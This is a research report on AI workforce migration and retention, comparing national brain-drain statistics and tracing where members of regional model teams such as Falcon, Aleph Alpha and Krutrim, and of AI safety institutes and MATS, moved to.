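In Zeki's data, India loses researchers at about the same rate as Korea, and its total loss is larger because it has more than eight times as many researchers. Both Zeki and LinkedIn show Korea losing about a third of 1 percent of its AI workers a year. LinkedIn's figure of −0.35 per 10,000 members is a net loss of about 145 people, based on Korea's 4.14 million members in 2024. Zeki's figure is a net loss of 21. AI Post called the LinkedIn figure proof of a brain drain, but the loss is small and LinkedIn has limited coverage of Korea.

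The sources agree that the UAE gains AI talent and India loses it, but they differ on how much. OECD.AI's notes on *LinkedIn data* advise caution about the figures for India, which doesn't meet OECD.AI's coverage rule but is included because of its economic importance.

Singapore has a net gain in LinkedIn's data and a net loss in Zeki's. Both could be right if engineers and data scientists move to Singapore for jobs at regional offices while researchers leave after finishing a doctorate. But Zeki's net loss is only 31 people. If, say, 400 people arrived and 431 left, chance could change the difference by more than 50 in either direction, so Zeki's figure is weak evidence that Singapore is losing researchers.

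### Can a country gain people while fewer arrive?

The United States has become much less attractive to AI researchers, but Zeki's data do not show a brain drain. The country still attracts more researchers than it loses, though its net gain fell from about 325 people a month in 2022 to 26 in 2025, a drop of 92 percent.

Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) states that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, and 80 percent in the last year alone. The chart beside this claim shows net flow, not arrivals. If the percentages also come from net flow, they overstate the fall in arrivals. Suppose 1,000 people arrive in one year and 700 leave, a net gain of 300. If 730 arrive the next year and 700 leave, the net gain is 30, so net flow has fallen by 90 percent but arrivals by only 27 percent.

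India shows the reverse, with a net loss that was far smaller in 2025 than in earlier years. ThePrint quotes the AI Index as describing India as a country in transition from exporting talent to absorbing it. Part of the change in both countries could come from late updates, because Zeki's data miss some of the newest moves, which makes recent gains and losses look smaller than they were. A real fall in moves from India to the United States would have much the same effect on the figures, and both may have happened.

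For regional projects, fewer moves to the United States could mean that more people stay, or that more go to the UAE or Switzerland or join an American lab's office in their home country.

### What carries over to safety researchers?

These figures can reasonably serve as a rough guide. Safety researchers at a Korean company face the same visa rules as the country's other AI workers, and probably a similar pay gap with the United States. They also have similar family and language ties to the country. If AI workers in general are leaving, at least some of the causes probably affect the safety team too.

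The figures can also help show whether a team's losses are unusual. The invented cohort of 24 safety researchers lost three people to labs abroad in two years. At most 1.4 percent of Korea's AI workers moved abroad for jobs in 2024. At that rate, a team of 24 would lose 0.7 people in two years on average, and the chance of losing three or more would be about 3 percent. A real Korean team with this record would have good reason to look for causes specific to the team, such as a lab recruiting its staff. The comparison assumes that people decide independently, so it would be less informative if the three had left together.

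The argument against applying national figures to safety researchers is that the groups counted include so few people like them. The Bank of Korea study counts both a data scientist at a bank and a cloud engineer at a shipping company as AI workers, and neither is likely to get an offer from Anthropic. Suppose a country has 500 researchers frontier labs want to hire, and 50 of them leave in a year. If 50 cloud engineers arrive in the same year, the national figure for net migration is zero, even though the country has lost a tenth of the people its model projects most need.

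Zeki's authors and inventors are closer to the people on a model team, but they work in every area of AI, from medical imaging to chip design. National categories can also leave out people who test models. Ji (2026) argues in *AI 확산 시대에 대응한 가치사슬 기반 AI 인력 분류체계 재정립* that Korea's official classification of AI workers centres on developers and does not properly reflect people who work on verification and trust.

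The teams are also too small to noticeably affect the totals. If all 24 people in a Korean safety cohort left the country in the same year, the share of the country's AI workers abroad would rise by less than 0.04 percentage points. A stable national figure is therefore not evidence that a safety team is keeping its researchers.

National figures also count only moves between countries. They miss a tester who leaves SK Telecom for a bank in Seoul or a frontier lab's Seoul office, so they don't measure how many people stay with a project or in the field. Even for moves abroad, the Development Data Partnership's *Cross-Border Mobility of High-Skilled Digital Talent in the Age of AI* describes LinkedIn flows as a partial view that must be combined with other data to judge the scale of a brain drain.

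National figures are more useful for judging how easily a project could replace the people it loses than for estimating a safety team's retention rate, because they don't show how often the team's members leave compared with other AI workers. An institute in the UAE can recruit in a country where migration adds 1 to 9 percent a year to the AI workforce, depending on the source, while a Korean project has to recruit in a country where slightly more AI workers leave than arrive. Even in the UAE, few of the new arrivals will know how to test a model for harmful replies in Arabic.

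## Where have people from particular model teams gone in industry?

The UAE gains AI workers overall, but only one of the 14 people who signed the 2023 paper on Falcon, its best-known model, also signed the 2025 paper on a later version. Four of the others had founded a company in Paris together. National totals cannot show this kind of movement, but public information is detailed enough to follow it for a few teams. Most of that information is about people who built models or about a company's whole staff, and safety researchers rarely appear in it.

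### The 2023 Falcon authors

*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, November 2023) describes three models with up to 180 billion parameters. It lists all 14 authors under one affiliation, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi, and the group is small enough to trace each person individually.

None of the 14 had a documented safety role, so this is a trace of model builders. The paper's appendix divides the work into engineering, pretraining, research and leadership, and the team left alignment to later work. The closest thing to safety work was preparing web text, which five authors shared. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) explains that this included blocking adult and fraudulent websites, using a list of 4.6 million domains. A generous rule might count those five as safety researchers,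 but most of the filtering was meant to remove spam, duplicates and badly extracted text.

| Last documented position | Authors |
|---|---|
| Co-founder of Adaptive ML | 4 |
| Hugging Face | 1 |
| Poolside, since left | 1 |
| TII, in July 2025 | 1 |
| Other employers in the UAE | 2 |
| TII in July 2024, nothing later | 1 |
| Untraced | 4 |

The largest group is the easiest to document because its members started a company. Kahn (2024), in *Team behind popular Falcon AI models unveils new startup with $20 million*, reported that Julien Launay, Baptiste Pannier and Daniel Hesslow had left for Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and then founded Adaptive ML. O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand, in *Seed Scout #16*, list six co-founders, including a fourth Falcon author, Alessandro Cappelli. The other two, Axel Marmet and Olivier Cruchant, are not on the Falcon paper's author list, but the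 same names appear in its acknowledgements, where Cruchant is listed as a member of Amazon's cloud team. A search based only on the author list would therefore miss a third of the founders.

Adaptive ML's product helps businesses adjust models through reinforcement learning on feedback from employees and customers. Model developers use related methods to train models to refuse some requests, but Kahn describes Adaptive ML's aim as making models more useful to each company. Joining Adaptive ML therefore does not count as entering safety work without other evidence.

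A fifth author had joined Hugging Face by 2024, according to the affiliation in *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues). That author's Hugging Face profile also lists Macrodata Labs, which may be a later employer. A sixth author worked at Poolside, which makes AI models for programming, but has since left, according to the contributor list in the company's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). That author has changed jobs at least twice, and the latest destination is unknown.

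Two authors left the model team but stayed in the UAE. Ebtesam Almazrouei, one of the project's leaders, founded the company AIE3 and now runs the AI office at Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance, according to DIPMF's conference programme, *Speakers of the 11th Edition*. Another author is a professor at Khalifa University, also in Abu Dhabi, according to the Aristotle Forum's speaker biography. INSEAD's *Global AI Leaders Series*, an undated event page, lists the same person as senior AI adviser to TII. If the two posts overlapped, the professor may not have left TII completely.

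The four untraced authors make up 29 percent of the list. They may not be hard to find, since this trace used papers, news reports and biographies without a thorough search for each person.

### Did the founders ever work for TII?

Nine of the main paper's 14 authors also wrote the paper on Falcon's training text, which came out five months earlier, in June 2023. That paper lists four of them at TII and the other five, including all four Adaptive ML founders, at LightOn, a French AI company.

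Other records only partly clear this up. The Org's *Baptiste Pannier* lists Pannier at LightOn until May 2023, at Hugging Face from June to September and at Adaptive ML from October, and lists no job at TII. Cryptologic Foundation's *Julien Launay* lists Launay at TII in 2022–23 and at LightOn from 2019 to 2023. Most likely, LightOn's staff worked on Falcon as partners, and some of them described this as working for TII.

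If so, the five left the project, but they did not leave TII as employees, and some may never have lived in the UAE. A count based on the affiliations in the main paper would record them as five researchers lost to the country. The dates would also be wrong, because Pannier had already been at Adaptive ML for a month when the paper appeared. A check each December would also miss the four months at Hugging Face.

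The effect on country retention is large, assuming that the six authors who went to Adaptive ML, Hugging Face and Poolside live outside the UAE and treating the author last seen at TII in 2024 as untraced.

| Cohort | In the UAE | Elsewhere | Unknown | Possible retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 authors | 3 | 6 | 5 | 21–57% |
| Without the five from LightOn | 3 | 1 | 5 | 33–89% |

Among people with known outcomes, retention is 33 percent in the first row and 75 percent in the second. The rates differ only because one row includes a partner company's staff in the cohort.

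Later author lists give a rough idea of who stayed on a project. *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (Malartic, Roy Chowdhury et al., 2024) has 17 authors, and *Falcon-H1* (Zuo, Velikanov et al., 2025) has 27.

| Starting group | Later list | Time between lists | Still listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 authors, November 2023 | July 2024 | 8 months | 3 (21%) |
| 14 authors, November 2023 | July 2025 | 20 months | 1 (7%) |
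| 4 authors at TII, June 2023 | July 2024 | 13 months | 3 (75%) |
| 4 authors at TII, June 2023 | July 2025 | 25 months | 1 (25%) |
| 17 authors, July 2024 | July 2025 | 12 months | 8 (47%) |

Five of the 11 people missing in the first row were from LightOn, so the drop is less severe than it looks. The 2024 team seems to have been steadier, with 47 percent of its members on the next year's list. That figure may understate how many stayed at TII, because TII was developing several models and some of the other nine people could have been working on another one.

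The founders' employer has since changed again. Datadog, an American company that sells software for monitoring computer systems, announced on 30 June that it had bought Adaptive ML and that the startup would join its AI research group (Datadog, 2026). Someone looking up the founders for the first time now might code their destination as "other company" and miss the startup.

### Aleph Alpha's new owner

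The same thing can happen to a whole regional project. In April 2026 Cohere, a Canadian model developer, and Aleph Alpha, once Germany's main hope for a national rival to OpenAI, announced a plan to combine. *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), the announcement from Schwarz Digits, an arm of Aleph Alpha's investor Schwarz Group, says the plan needs approval from shareholders and the authorities. The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* describes the deal as an acquisition by Cohere, the larger company. Aleph Alpha's shareholders would get one Cohere share for every nine of their own, and the combined company would keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in both countries.

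This evidence covers all employees, with no separate figure for safety staff. On the day a deal transfers control of a German company abroad, the share of its staff working for a German-controlled company falls to zero, even though nobody has left and country retention is still 100 percent.

The deal could still cause real departures later if some people dislike the new owner, though others may stay because they now have shares in a more valuable company. Measuring this would require a staff list from before the announcement.

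A list of Aleph Alpha's staff at the April 2026 takeover would miss anyone who left in the preceding 19 months, when people who had joined to train large models had plenty of reasons to go. In September 2024 the company stopped competing to build ever-larger models and began to concentrate on a platform that could also run other companies' models. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, stepped down as chief executive in October 2025 and left in early 2026. The company cut about 50 jobs at around the same time, but The Decoder does not report which teams were affected. Those on the list would have chosen to stay through the changes of strategy and leadership, so they might also be less likely to leave afterwards.

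Andrulis soon announced a new AI startup with the consulting firm Roland Berger. Connor Leahy's earlier departure is more relevant to safety, as a clear case of someone moving from a regional model company to a safety startup. Leahy, known for co-founding the open research group EleutherAI, worked at Aleph Alpha before co-founding Conjecture, a London alignment research company, in 2022.

Leahy's move from Aleph Alpha to Conjecture is a less clear case of field retention. Leahy was already speaking publicly about the risks of AI before founding Conjecture, but that doesn't show that the job at Aleph Alpha was a safety job. If it was mainly model research, Leahy entered the field on leaving the company, and a cohort restricted to documented safety staff would leave Leahy out. The move also came long before the change of strategy, so Aleph Alpha's later troubles cannot have caused it.

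### Layoffs at Krutrim

Krutrim, an Indian company founded by Bhavish Aggarwal of the ride-hailing firm Ola, promised models for India's languages, along with its own chips and cloud service. Sil reported in *Can Bhavish Aggarwal Drag Ola Krutrim Out Of The Rut?*, for the business site Inc42, that its staff fell from more than 550 in August 2025 to roughly 150 to 160 by March 2026, a drop of at least 71 percent. By then Krutrim had paused work on its language model and was concentrating on cloud services. The figures come from unnamed sources, and the company declined to comment on the exits and layoffs.

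They cover all employees, including chip designers and sales staff. Business Today gives the sizes of three rounds of layoffs in 2025, which can be compared with Sil's headcounts.

| Date | Event | People |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Layoffs | Dozens |
| July 2025 | Layoffs | More than 100 |
| August 2025 | Headcount | More than 550 |
| September 2025 | Layoffs | About 50 |
| March 2026 | Headcount | 150–160 |

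Press reports put the total number of layoffs at nearly 200, but the two largest rounds probably took place before the August headcount, so they would not explain the fall in staff after it. Only the September round clearly falls between the two headcounts, and it accounts for about 50 of the 390 or more jobs that disappeared. The other 340 or more must be a mixture of resignations and later layoffs, whose size Sil does not give. More than 390 people could have left, because the company may have hired others between the headcounts.

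The 2025 layoffs mainly affected the linguistics team, according to Business Today. Outlook Business' *Bhavish Aggarwal’s AI Bet Hits Another Snag as Kruti Goes Offline* reports that one round of about 50 layoffs included team leads and people who transcribed Bengali, Malayalam and Punjabi. Sil adds that the most recent layoffs affected the AI research, linguistics and chip teams.

Transcribers are safety researchers only if they also worked on safety data, and nothing in these reports suggests they did. Still, as with Khmer at SEA-LION, losing them could leave nobody able to test the model properly in Bengali.

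Outlook Business' *Ola's Krutrim in Crisis* counted about a dozen resignations by senior staff. One was a director of evaluation and AI data, the listed post closest to safety testing. The article does not report whether the job included safety tests or where the director went next.

Former executives mostly gave reasons for leaving other than being hired away. They described deadlines they thought impossible, sudden changes of direction and growing worries about money. One left the cloud division because Aggarwal wanted in six months what had taken Amazon about 25 years. A team that had collected data and trained models suddenly had to build a search product on top of other people's models. Some senior staff had given up secure jobs for what they saw as a national mission, so pay was probably not their main concern.

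None of this rules out outside offers. People who leave a failing company often have another job waiting, and in an interview they may prefer to talk about the old employer. Sil notes that Sarvam AI, Gnani and other Indian model developers were growing at the time. If former Krutrim staff went there, their skills stayed in India, and some may be working on a model again.

A professional profile would not distinguish a layoff from a resignation, because both appear as an end date followed by a new employer. The reason for leaving needs its own column, with "unknown" as an option. A funder who matched foreign salaries to keep researchers at home would have achieved little at Krutrim, because the company itself ended many of the jobs.

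### Do teams lose people when they lose state support?

South Korea's national model contest is fairly close to an experiment on this question, because the ministry stopped supporting some teams and kept supporting others. Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that the teams led by Naver Cloud and NC AI were eliminated in January 2026. Motif Technologies, a startup that joined later to fill a vacant place, was eliminated in August. If state support helps teams keep their staff, these three should now be losing people faster than the three that remain.

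The August decision is especially useful for comparison because the four teams' scores were close. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was 4 points out of 40 on benchmarks, 2.4 out of 35 in the expert assessment and 5 out of 25 in the user assessment. Motif's model also ranked tenth in the world on an independent index, higher than any other model from outside the United States and China, though the ministry marked it down for usability. So Motif was not an obviously weaker team whose staff would have left anyway, and the surviving teams are a reasonable comparison group.

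NAVER's case is harder to interpret because its other businesses could keep paying the team. The loss may affect a startup like Motif more.

Suppose NAVER kept 85 percent of its model team in the year before it lost support and 70 percent in the year after, while SK Telecom's rate fell from 85 to 80 percent over the same two years. NAVER's retention would have dropped by 10 points more than SK Telecom's, and the elimination might explain that difference if the two rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount. In a team of 60, 10 points is only six people, and one group of friends leaving together could produce that.

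NAVER's contributor list from January 2026 can serve as a starting point, but there is no later list to compare it with. Based on its two lists, SK Telecom retained between 58 and 83 percent of its contributors over seven months. The only sign of a move from an eliminated team to a surviving one is a NAVER intern whose name appears on SK Telecom's August list, and an intern would probably have left anyway.

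Neither Lee nor Nam mentions departures from the eliminated teams. An industry official told Nam that the contest had enlarged the pool of skilled people, but that companies might look technically weak after losing. Both effects could make staff leave, since other employers would have more people to recruit and staff might find the losing companies less attractive. It is too early to say that losing state support had no effect, because by December 2026 only 11 months had passed since the January decision and less than four since the August one. Some people may also be waiting to see whether the planned frontier programme gives their company a second chance.

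A study of these teams would also have to cover moves to foreign AI companies' offices in Seoul. OpenAI opened a Korean office in 2025, Anthropic announced one for early 2026, and Google has had one for years. These offices may have hired researchers from the contest's teams, but new national offices often begin with sales, policy and customer support. The study would have to trace individual researchers and check whether their new jobs involve research.

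### Moves by safety researchers

An Apertus contributor's apparent move to Anthropic is still the best-documented case of someone going from a regional project to a frontier lab's safety staff, although the identification depends on a name match.

LibrAI, a startup in Abu Dhabi that tests AI systems for safety, may be an example of a different route. It grew out of MBZUAI, the AI university that helped develop Jais, an Arabic language model. If LibrAI's founders had worked on making Jais safe, they would have left a regional project but stayed in both the country and the field. A government would probably like that outcome best after keeping them on the project. Confirming this would mean comparing the founders' names with the Jais contributor list and their safety papers, and checking whether they kept their university posts, as founders from universities often do.

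Researchers who have published papers on safety in several languages are another group worth following. Some may have gone on to Cohere, Google or Anthropic, which all need people who can test models in languages other than English. But someone who wrote a paper on harmful requests in Korean may have been a student in another country, or may already have worked for one of these companies at the time. It would be better to start with the safety papers from one regional project and follow every author.

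### Which routes are documented?

| Route | Documented cases | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Founding a startup | 7 people, 4 companies | Model building or leadership; possibly safety in one case |
| Joining Hugging Face or Poolside | 2 people | Model building |
| Joining a frontier lab | 1 person, by a name match | Included safety research |
| New owner | Staff of Aleph Alpha, if the deal is complete | All kinds |
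| Layoff, next job unknown | Nearly 200 at Krutrim, about 50 at Aleph Alpha | All kinds, many in languages at Krutrim |

The seven founders are Almazrouei, Leahy, Andrulis and the four at Adaptive ML. Founders make up most of the named cases partly because they get more publicity than other people who change jobs.

These cases cannot be combined into a rate, because that would require a list of safety researchers and an outcome for each, and no case has both. The Falcon paper has a complete list, but nobody on it had a documented safety role. Krutrim has headcounts without names or destinations. The two people named as leaving Aleph Alpha are prominent, and their choices may have little in common with a safety tester's.

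The Falcon authors are too few to support a general estimate, even for model builders. None of the nine traced authors is known to have joined a frontier lab, but the 95 percent Wilson interval for zero out of nine runs up to 30 percent. Four of the 14 authors, or 29 percent, founded Adaptive ML, with an interval from 12 to 55 percent. That interval assumes the four made independent decisions, but they had worked together at LightOn and started the same company.

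## Do safety researchers move into government institutes or universities, or leave safety work?

The best-documented moves from regional model teams into government are by two South Korean executives who led model development and were not safety researchers. Ha Jung-woo headed Naver Cloud's AI Innovation Center before becoming the country's first presidential AI secretary. After a failed run for parliament, Ha returned to government in August 2026 in a minister-level post on the presidential council for AI strategy, according to Nam's *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (2026). Bae Kyung-hoon headed LG AI Research and is now deputy prime minister and science minister. Bae's ministry runs the national model contest, in which LG AI Research still competes.

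Both moves reduced project retention but not country retention. They are weak evidence about a safety tester's prospects, because presidents choose ministers and advisers partly for political reasons. A tester who wants to work for the state is more likely to apply to the national safety institute.

In 2024 the president of ETRI, the public research organisation that hosts that institute, named Ha as a candidate to lead it, The Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the First Director of Korea's AI Safety Research Institute* (2024) reported. The government had just let ETRI spend its income from technology licences on salaries, which made it easier to compete with company pay. Kim Myung-joo, a university professor of information security, got the job.

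### How many people could the institutes take?

Korea's institute is small. It opened in November 2024 with eight people on loan from ETRI and plans for about 30, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* (2024). The most recent figures, from a lawmaker's office, cover only the team that evaluates AI models. That team has seven members, one of whom works on law and standards, according to Kim Dong-won's *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐* (September 2026).

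| Institute | Date of figure | Staff | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | September 2026 | 7 | Evaluation office only |
| Japan | December 2025 | 35 | All staff, 20 of them full-time |
| Japan | September 2026 | 31 | Staff, from the Korean lawmaker's data |
| United States | September 2026 | 34 | Staff, from the same data |
| United Kingdom | September 2026 | About 200 | All staff, more than 100 of them technical |

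The two Japanese figures may differ only in how part-time staff were counted. In a draft plan from December 2025, the government promised to double the institute's staff, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*. The Korean lawmaker's data give a target of 60 staff for 2026 and 200 in the long run, so most of that hiring had yet to happen as of September.

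These numbers limit how many people can have taken this route. SK Telecom's first model report alone lists 60 contributors. Even if all six of Korea's technical evaluators had come from that team, they would be only a tenth of it.

The Korean institute has a good reason to recruit from the model teams. Kim Myung-joo told ZDNet Korea in November 2026 that the institute had carried out safety evaluations for the national model contest, and that results can differ between English and Korean. But someone hired from a competing team might have to stay out of any evaluation of that team's model, which would leave only five technical evaluators. Kim also wants private firms to take over evaluations in specialist areas, because the institute cannot do them all. If that happens, more testers may end up at those firms than at the institute.

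### Why a move to an institute can be hard to see

The four Asian institutes have different arrangements with the organisations that employ their staff, and each hides a different kind of move.

| Country | Arrangement | How a move may look in the data |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Part of a public research institute, ETRI | A move to ETRI, or no move at all |
| Japan | Secretariat in a government agency, with secondments and partner institutes | No move, or a second affiliation |
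| Singapore | Centre at Nanyang Technological University | A move to a university |
| India | Network of partner institutions | A move to a university, or no move at all |

ETRI lists the safety institute among its own units, and the institute's recruitment page, *AISI Career*, sends applicants to ETRI's hiring site. A researcher who leaves SK Telecom for the institute could therefore appear in OpenAlex as an ETRI employee. Because ETRI also works on telecommunications and computing, someone classifying the move might wrongly conclude that the researcher had left safety work. According to the ETRI Webzine, ETRI also develops a Korean language model called Eagle. If someone on the Eagle team moved to the safety institute, their papers could list ETRI as their affiliation both before and after the move.

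A university hosts Singapore's safety institute, and another, the National University of Singapore, hosts AI Singapore, which includes the SEA-LION team. A tester who left that team for the institute could therefore seem to have made an ordinary academic move. In India's network, by contrast, a professor at a partner institution can take on safety projects for the government without changing jobs.

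Japan's institute, J-AISI, relies heavily on staff who keep a link to another employer. Twelve ministries and agencies and five public research and technology bodies take part, and one of the five, the government IT agency IPA, houses the secretariat. J-AISI's recruitment guide, *AISI採用、出向ガイド* (2025), describes the terms. The home employer signs a secondment contract with IPA, which pays the secondee's salary to that employer. Full-time secondees return to their company one day a month to report and to hear what it needs. Specialists can instead join for two or three days a week. Other experts are paid by the hour, and working group members are unpaid volunteers.

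The guide lists returning to the home company, research posts and work for international bodies as possible next steps. It describes the institute as a hub on the way to the next stage of a career.

Papers do not record these arrangements consistently. A paper in the programme of JSAI 2025, a Japanese AI conference, has two authors from J-AISI, Japan's safety institute, and both list another employer first. One of them is the institute's executive director, Akiko Murakami, who is also an executive at the insurer Sompo. Software that kept only the first affiliation would record her under Sompo and miss her role at J-AISI. In *AI-IRS* (Nimura, 2026), a J-AISI chief researcher also lists a post in an IPA department.

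### A safety researcher with two posts

The closest documented case of a regional project's safety researcher joining a national institute is also Japanese. Satoshi Sekine is a professor at the National Institute of Informatics (NII) and has led its working group on AI safety. NII's language model centre develops open Japanese models. By July 2026, Sekine was also a deputy executive director of J-AISI, according to J-AISI (2026).

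The second post is hard to date. The May 2025 JSAI programme lists Sekine only at NII. Slides for a symposium that October, *生成AIの安全性ベンチマークをAll Japan/One Teamで構築するプロジェクト* (Sekine, 2025), list both NII and J-AISI. A month later, the title slide of *Building Safety on Japanese LLM* (Sekine, 2025) lists only NII. J-AISI's December recruitment guide names two deputy directors, neither of whom is Sekine.

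Sekine most likely began working with J-AISI in 2025 while staying at NII, and became a deputy director in 2026. If so, the country's safety institute gained an experienced researcher, and the model project may have lost only some of Sekine's time. A coder who saw the November slides would record no change, but one who saw only J-AISI's July list might record a departure from NII that probably didn't happen.

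Other NII researchers can contribute to J-AISI without a post there. *Introduction to AI safety initiatives on the J-AISI Partnership* (J-AISI, 2025) lists projects at NII to create a safety test set and to run a large experiment on human evaluation of AI safety. This gives the state some of the benefit of hiring the researchers while they stay at NII. A count of moves will therefore understate how much the model project and the institute share.

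### Do they go to universities?

Clear cases of safety staff leaving a regional project for a university post are hard to find. This may be partly because some of them already hold one. The Apertus team works at two universities, and NII is a public research institute with its own professors. A company researcher can also take a university post without resigning. One organiser of a session at the JSAI conference listed affiliations with both a university and ELYZA, a company that develops Japanese language models, so under the overlap rule that person has not moved.

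There is more evidence of researchers being drawn to companies, although little of it concerns safety. One case is the Apertus doctoral student who appears to have joined Anthropic. Much of the wider argument rests on pay. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026) cites a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to a single researcher. That is about $62.5 million a year, more than nine times the annual budget of Korea's safety institute (8.9 billion won, or about $6.6 million). The offer shows how far public employers are from matching the highest pay. But the researcher had co-founded a startup, so the offer is not evidence that universities are losing researchers, and someone who tests models in Lao is unlikely to get a similar one. A study of whether ordinary safety researchers leave universities over pay would need their actual offers, including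 the ones they turned down.

### Has someone left safety work?

Field retention is hard to judge when a researcher's new job is only partly about safety. For example, a hypothetical researcher wrote refusal data in Korean for two years, then joined another company's post-training team in January 2026. The researcher now spends four days a week teaching the model to follow ordinary instructions and one day on refusals.

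Later papers would probably give the wrong answer here, although they are the easiest evidence to collect. A paper on the refusal data comes out in mid-2026, but the researcher did the work in the old job. The new employer publishes a model report with a safety chapter and 150 authors. A keyword search finds "safety" in both, so the researcher is counted as still working in the field. It would help to count only papers about work done after the move and to check the contributor list for what the researcher did, but this could leave no evidence until 2027.

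A job title is more up to date, but it may not show whether someone still works on safety. A "research engineer, post-training" could work on instruction-following, refusals or both. A vacancy notice gives more detail than a title, but the employer wrote it before the person started.

Job descriptions at safety institutes can mislead in the opposite direction. In December 2025, J-AISI was recruiting for seven teams, including strategy, standards and international relations. A researcher who goes from attacking models to find weaknesses to drafting international standards still works on AI safety in a broad sense, but no longer tests models. A study that counts this move as staying in the field should also report how many people still do technical safety work.

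Asking researchers directly is the best way to learn whether they have left safety work, provided the question allows for mixed jobs. MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, surveyed its former fellows in 2024 and offered "working/interning on AI capabilities" (making models more able rather than safer) as one description of their current work. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) lists three who chose it. One was on a team that trains Anthropic's models, which fits the label. But another described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", and the third was working on startups meant to improve AI safety. An analyst who relied on the category alone would have recorded all three as having left safety work.

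| Test | What it finds for the Korean researcher | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Topics of later papers | Refusal data from the old job, a report with a safety chapter | Still in safety |
| Job title | Research engineer, post-training | Unknown |
| Survey with one choice | "Model training" | Left |
| Survey about working time | One day in five on refusals | Depends on the threshold |

It would be better to ask people how they divided their time between named tasks in the past month. Analysts could then count separately those who spend at least half their time on safety and those who do any safety work. The researcher in the example would count as having left safety work under the first measure but not the second. If most of a cohort does some safety work but spends less than half its time on it, a single rate of retention in the field would hide that.

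The answer can also change, so it is worth checking again in a few years. Sekine worked on general instruction data for Japanese models at RIKEN, another public research institute, before taking up safety at NII. The Korean researcher could make a similar move.

### What happened to people trained in AI safety?

MATS has the most detailed outcome data on people who trained for this work. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, an advertisement for the programme, reports 446 fellows over four years and says that about 80 percent of former fellows work directly in AI safety or security. Another MATS advertisement limits the 80 percent figure to people who finished before 2025.

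The 2024 survey is more useful because its response rate is known. Richards reported that 72 people replied, or 46 percent of those who took part in the first four programmes, between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. Of those who replied, 49 percent were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29 percent were doing alignment research independently. Only one person (1.4 percent) was working on capabilities. The full list includes two more, who replied later and are not counted in the statistics.

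Together that makes 78 percent in alignment work, close to the advertised figure. But a 46 percent response rate implies about 157 former fellows, about 85 of whom did not reply. The true share would be 36 percent if none of those 85 were in alignment work and 90 percent if all of them were, though both extremes are unlikely. People with a job in the field have more reason to answer a survey from the programme that helped them get there, so the true share is probably below 78 percent.

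MATS ran another survey in the third quarter of 2025, with 123 respondents. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an unsigned analysis by MATS, uses 106 of the responses and warns that successful former fellows were more likely to take part. It gives no response rate, but if the survey went to all 446 fellows in the later announcement, 28 percent replied. The rate would be somewhat higher if some of the 446 joined after the survey.

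This survey is newer, but its results are hard to use. In the text, the share working at AI safety organisations is 50 to 80 percent or more, depending on the group. In the table, it is 83 to 100 percent, or about 101 of the 106 people. The table also places about 86 of them at frontier labs, so at least 81 people would have to be in both categories. So large an overlap looks more like a coding error, although a member of Anthropic's safety team could reasonably be in both. Missing answers cannot explain the overlap, because the analysis counts them as "no". In addition, about a third of the 106 came from the eighth programme, which ran that same summer, so they had hardly had time to leave the field.

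The 2024 survey is therefore better evidence of what former MATS fellows do, even though it is older, but it is still weak evidence about regional model teams. MATS chooses people who have already decided on a career in AI safety, and in 2026 it made offers to about 120 of some 2,200 applicants. A member of the SEA-LION team may have started testing for harmful replies because the project needed someone who could read Khmer. That person may be just as good at the work but less attached to the field.

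Opportunities also differ. Fellows spend 12 weeks in Berkeley, in London or online, with mentors from organisations such as Anthropic, OpenAI and the British safety institute, some of which may later hire them. The British institute has about 200 staff. A tester in Seoul who wants to stay in Korea and work for the state can apply to an institute with six technical evaluators.

A fellowship ends after a few months, so every fellow has to find something else to do, and the MATS survey shows how many found it in safety. But someone on a regional team usually has a job they can keep. They could stay in safety work for years without looking for another post, or stop doing it without changing employer if a manager gives them other work. The closest equivalent for regional projects would be to ask everyone who did safety work on Apertus or SEA-LION how they spend their time now. With only a few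 dozen people to ask, a project could follow up with those who do not reply.

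## What can no career record reveal?

Even an accurate career record doesn't show why someone changed jobs. Suppose a safety tester left a model team in Seoul in March 2026 and joined a frontier lab in London in May. The tester may have wanted higher pay, or may have started looking for work when the project cut its safety budget. The project would have needed a different remedy in each case, but the record would be the same, so someone has to ask the tester why they left.

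### Why did they leave?

In November 2025, the Bank of Korea published a survey of more than 2,700 science and engineering professionals in Korea and abroad. Asia Business Daily's *70% of STEM Workers in Their 20s and 30s Considering Overseas Jobs* reports that 42.9 percent of those working in Korea were considering a move abroad within three years and 5.9 percent had concrete plans. The group in Korea consisted of 1,916 people with a master's degree or doctorate, according to *韩民调:大批理工科人才欲“逃离韩国”,薪酬待遇成为主因* (黎, 2025), a Chinese-language summary of the Korean coverage. In IT, software and communications, the field closest to a model team's work, 44.9 percent were considering a move. Neither article gives a separate figure for AI or AI safety.

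Pay was the most common reason, named by 66.7 percent, while 61.1 percent named research networks and the wider research environment and 48.8 percent named career opportunities. People could evidently give more than one answer. Average pay abroad is about twice as high as in Korea, and it peaks after about 13 years in a job, compared with 19 in Korea.

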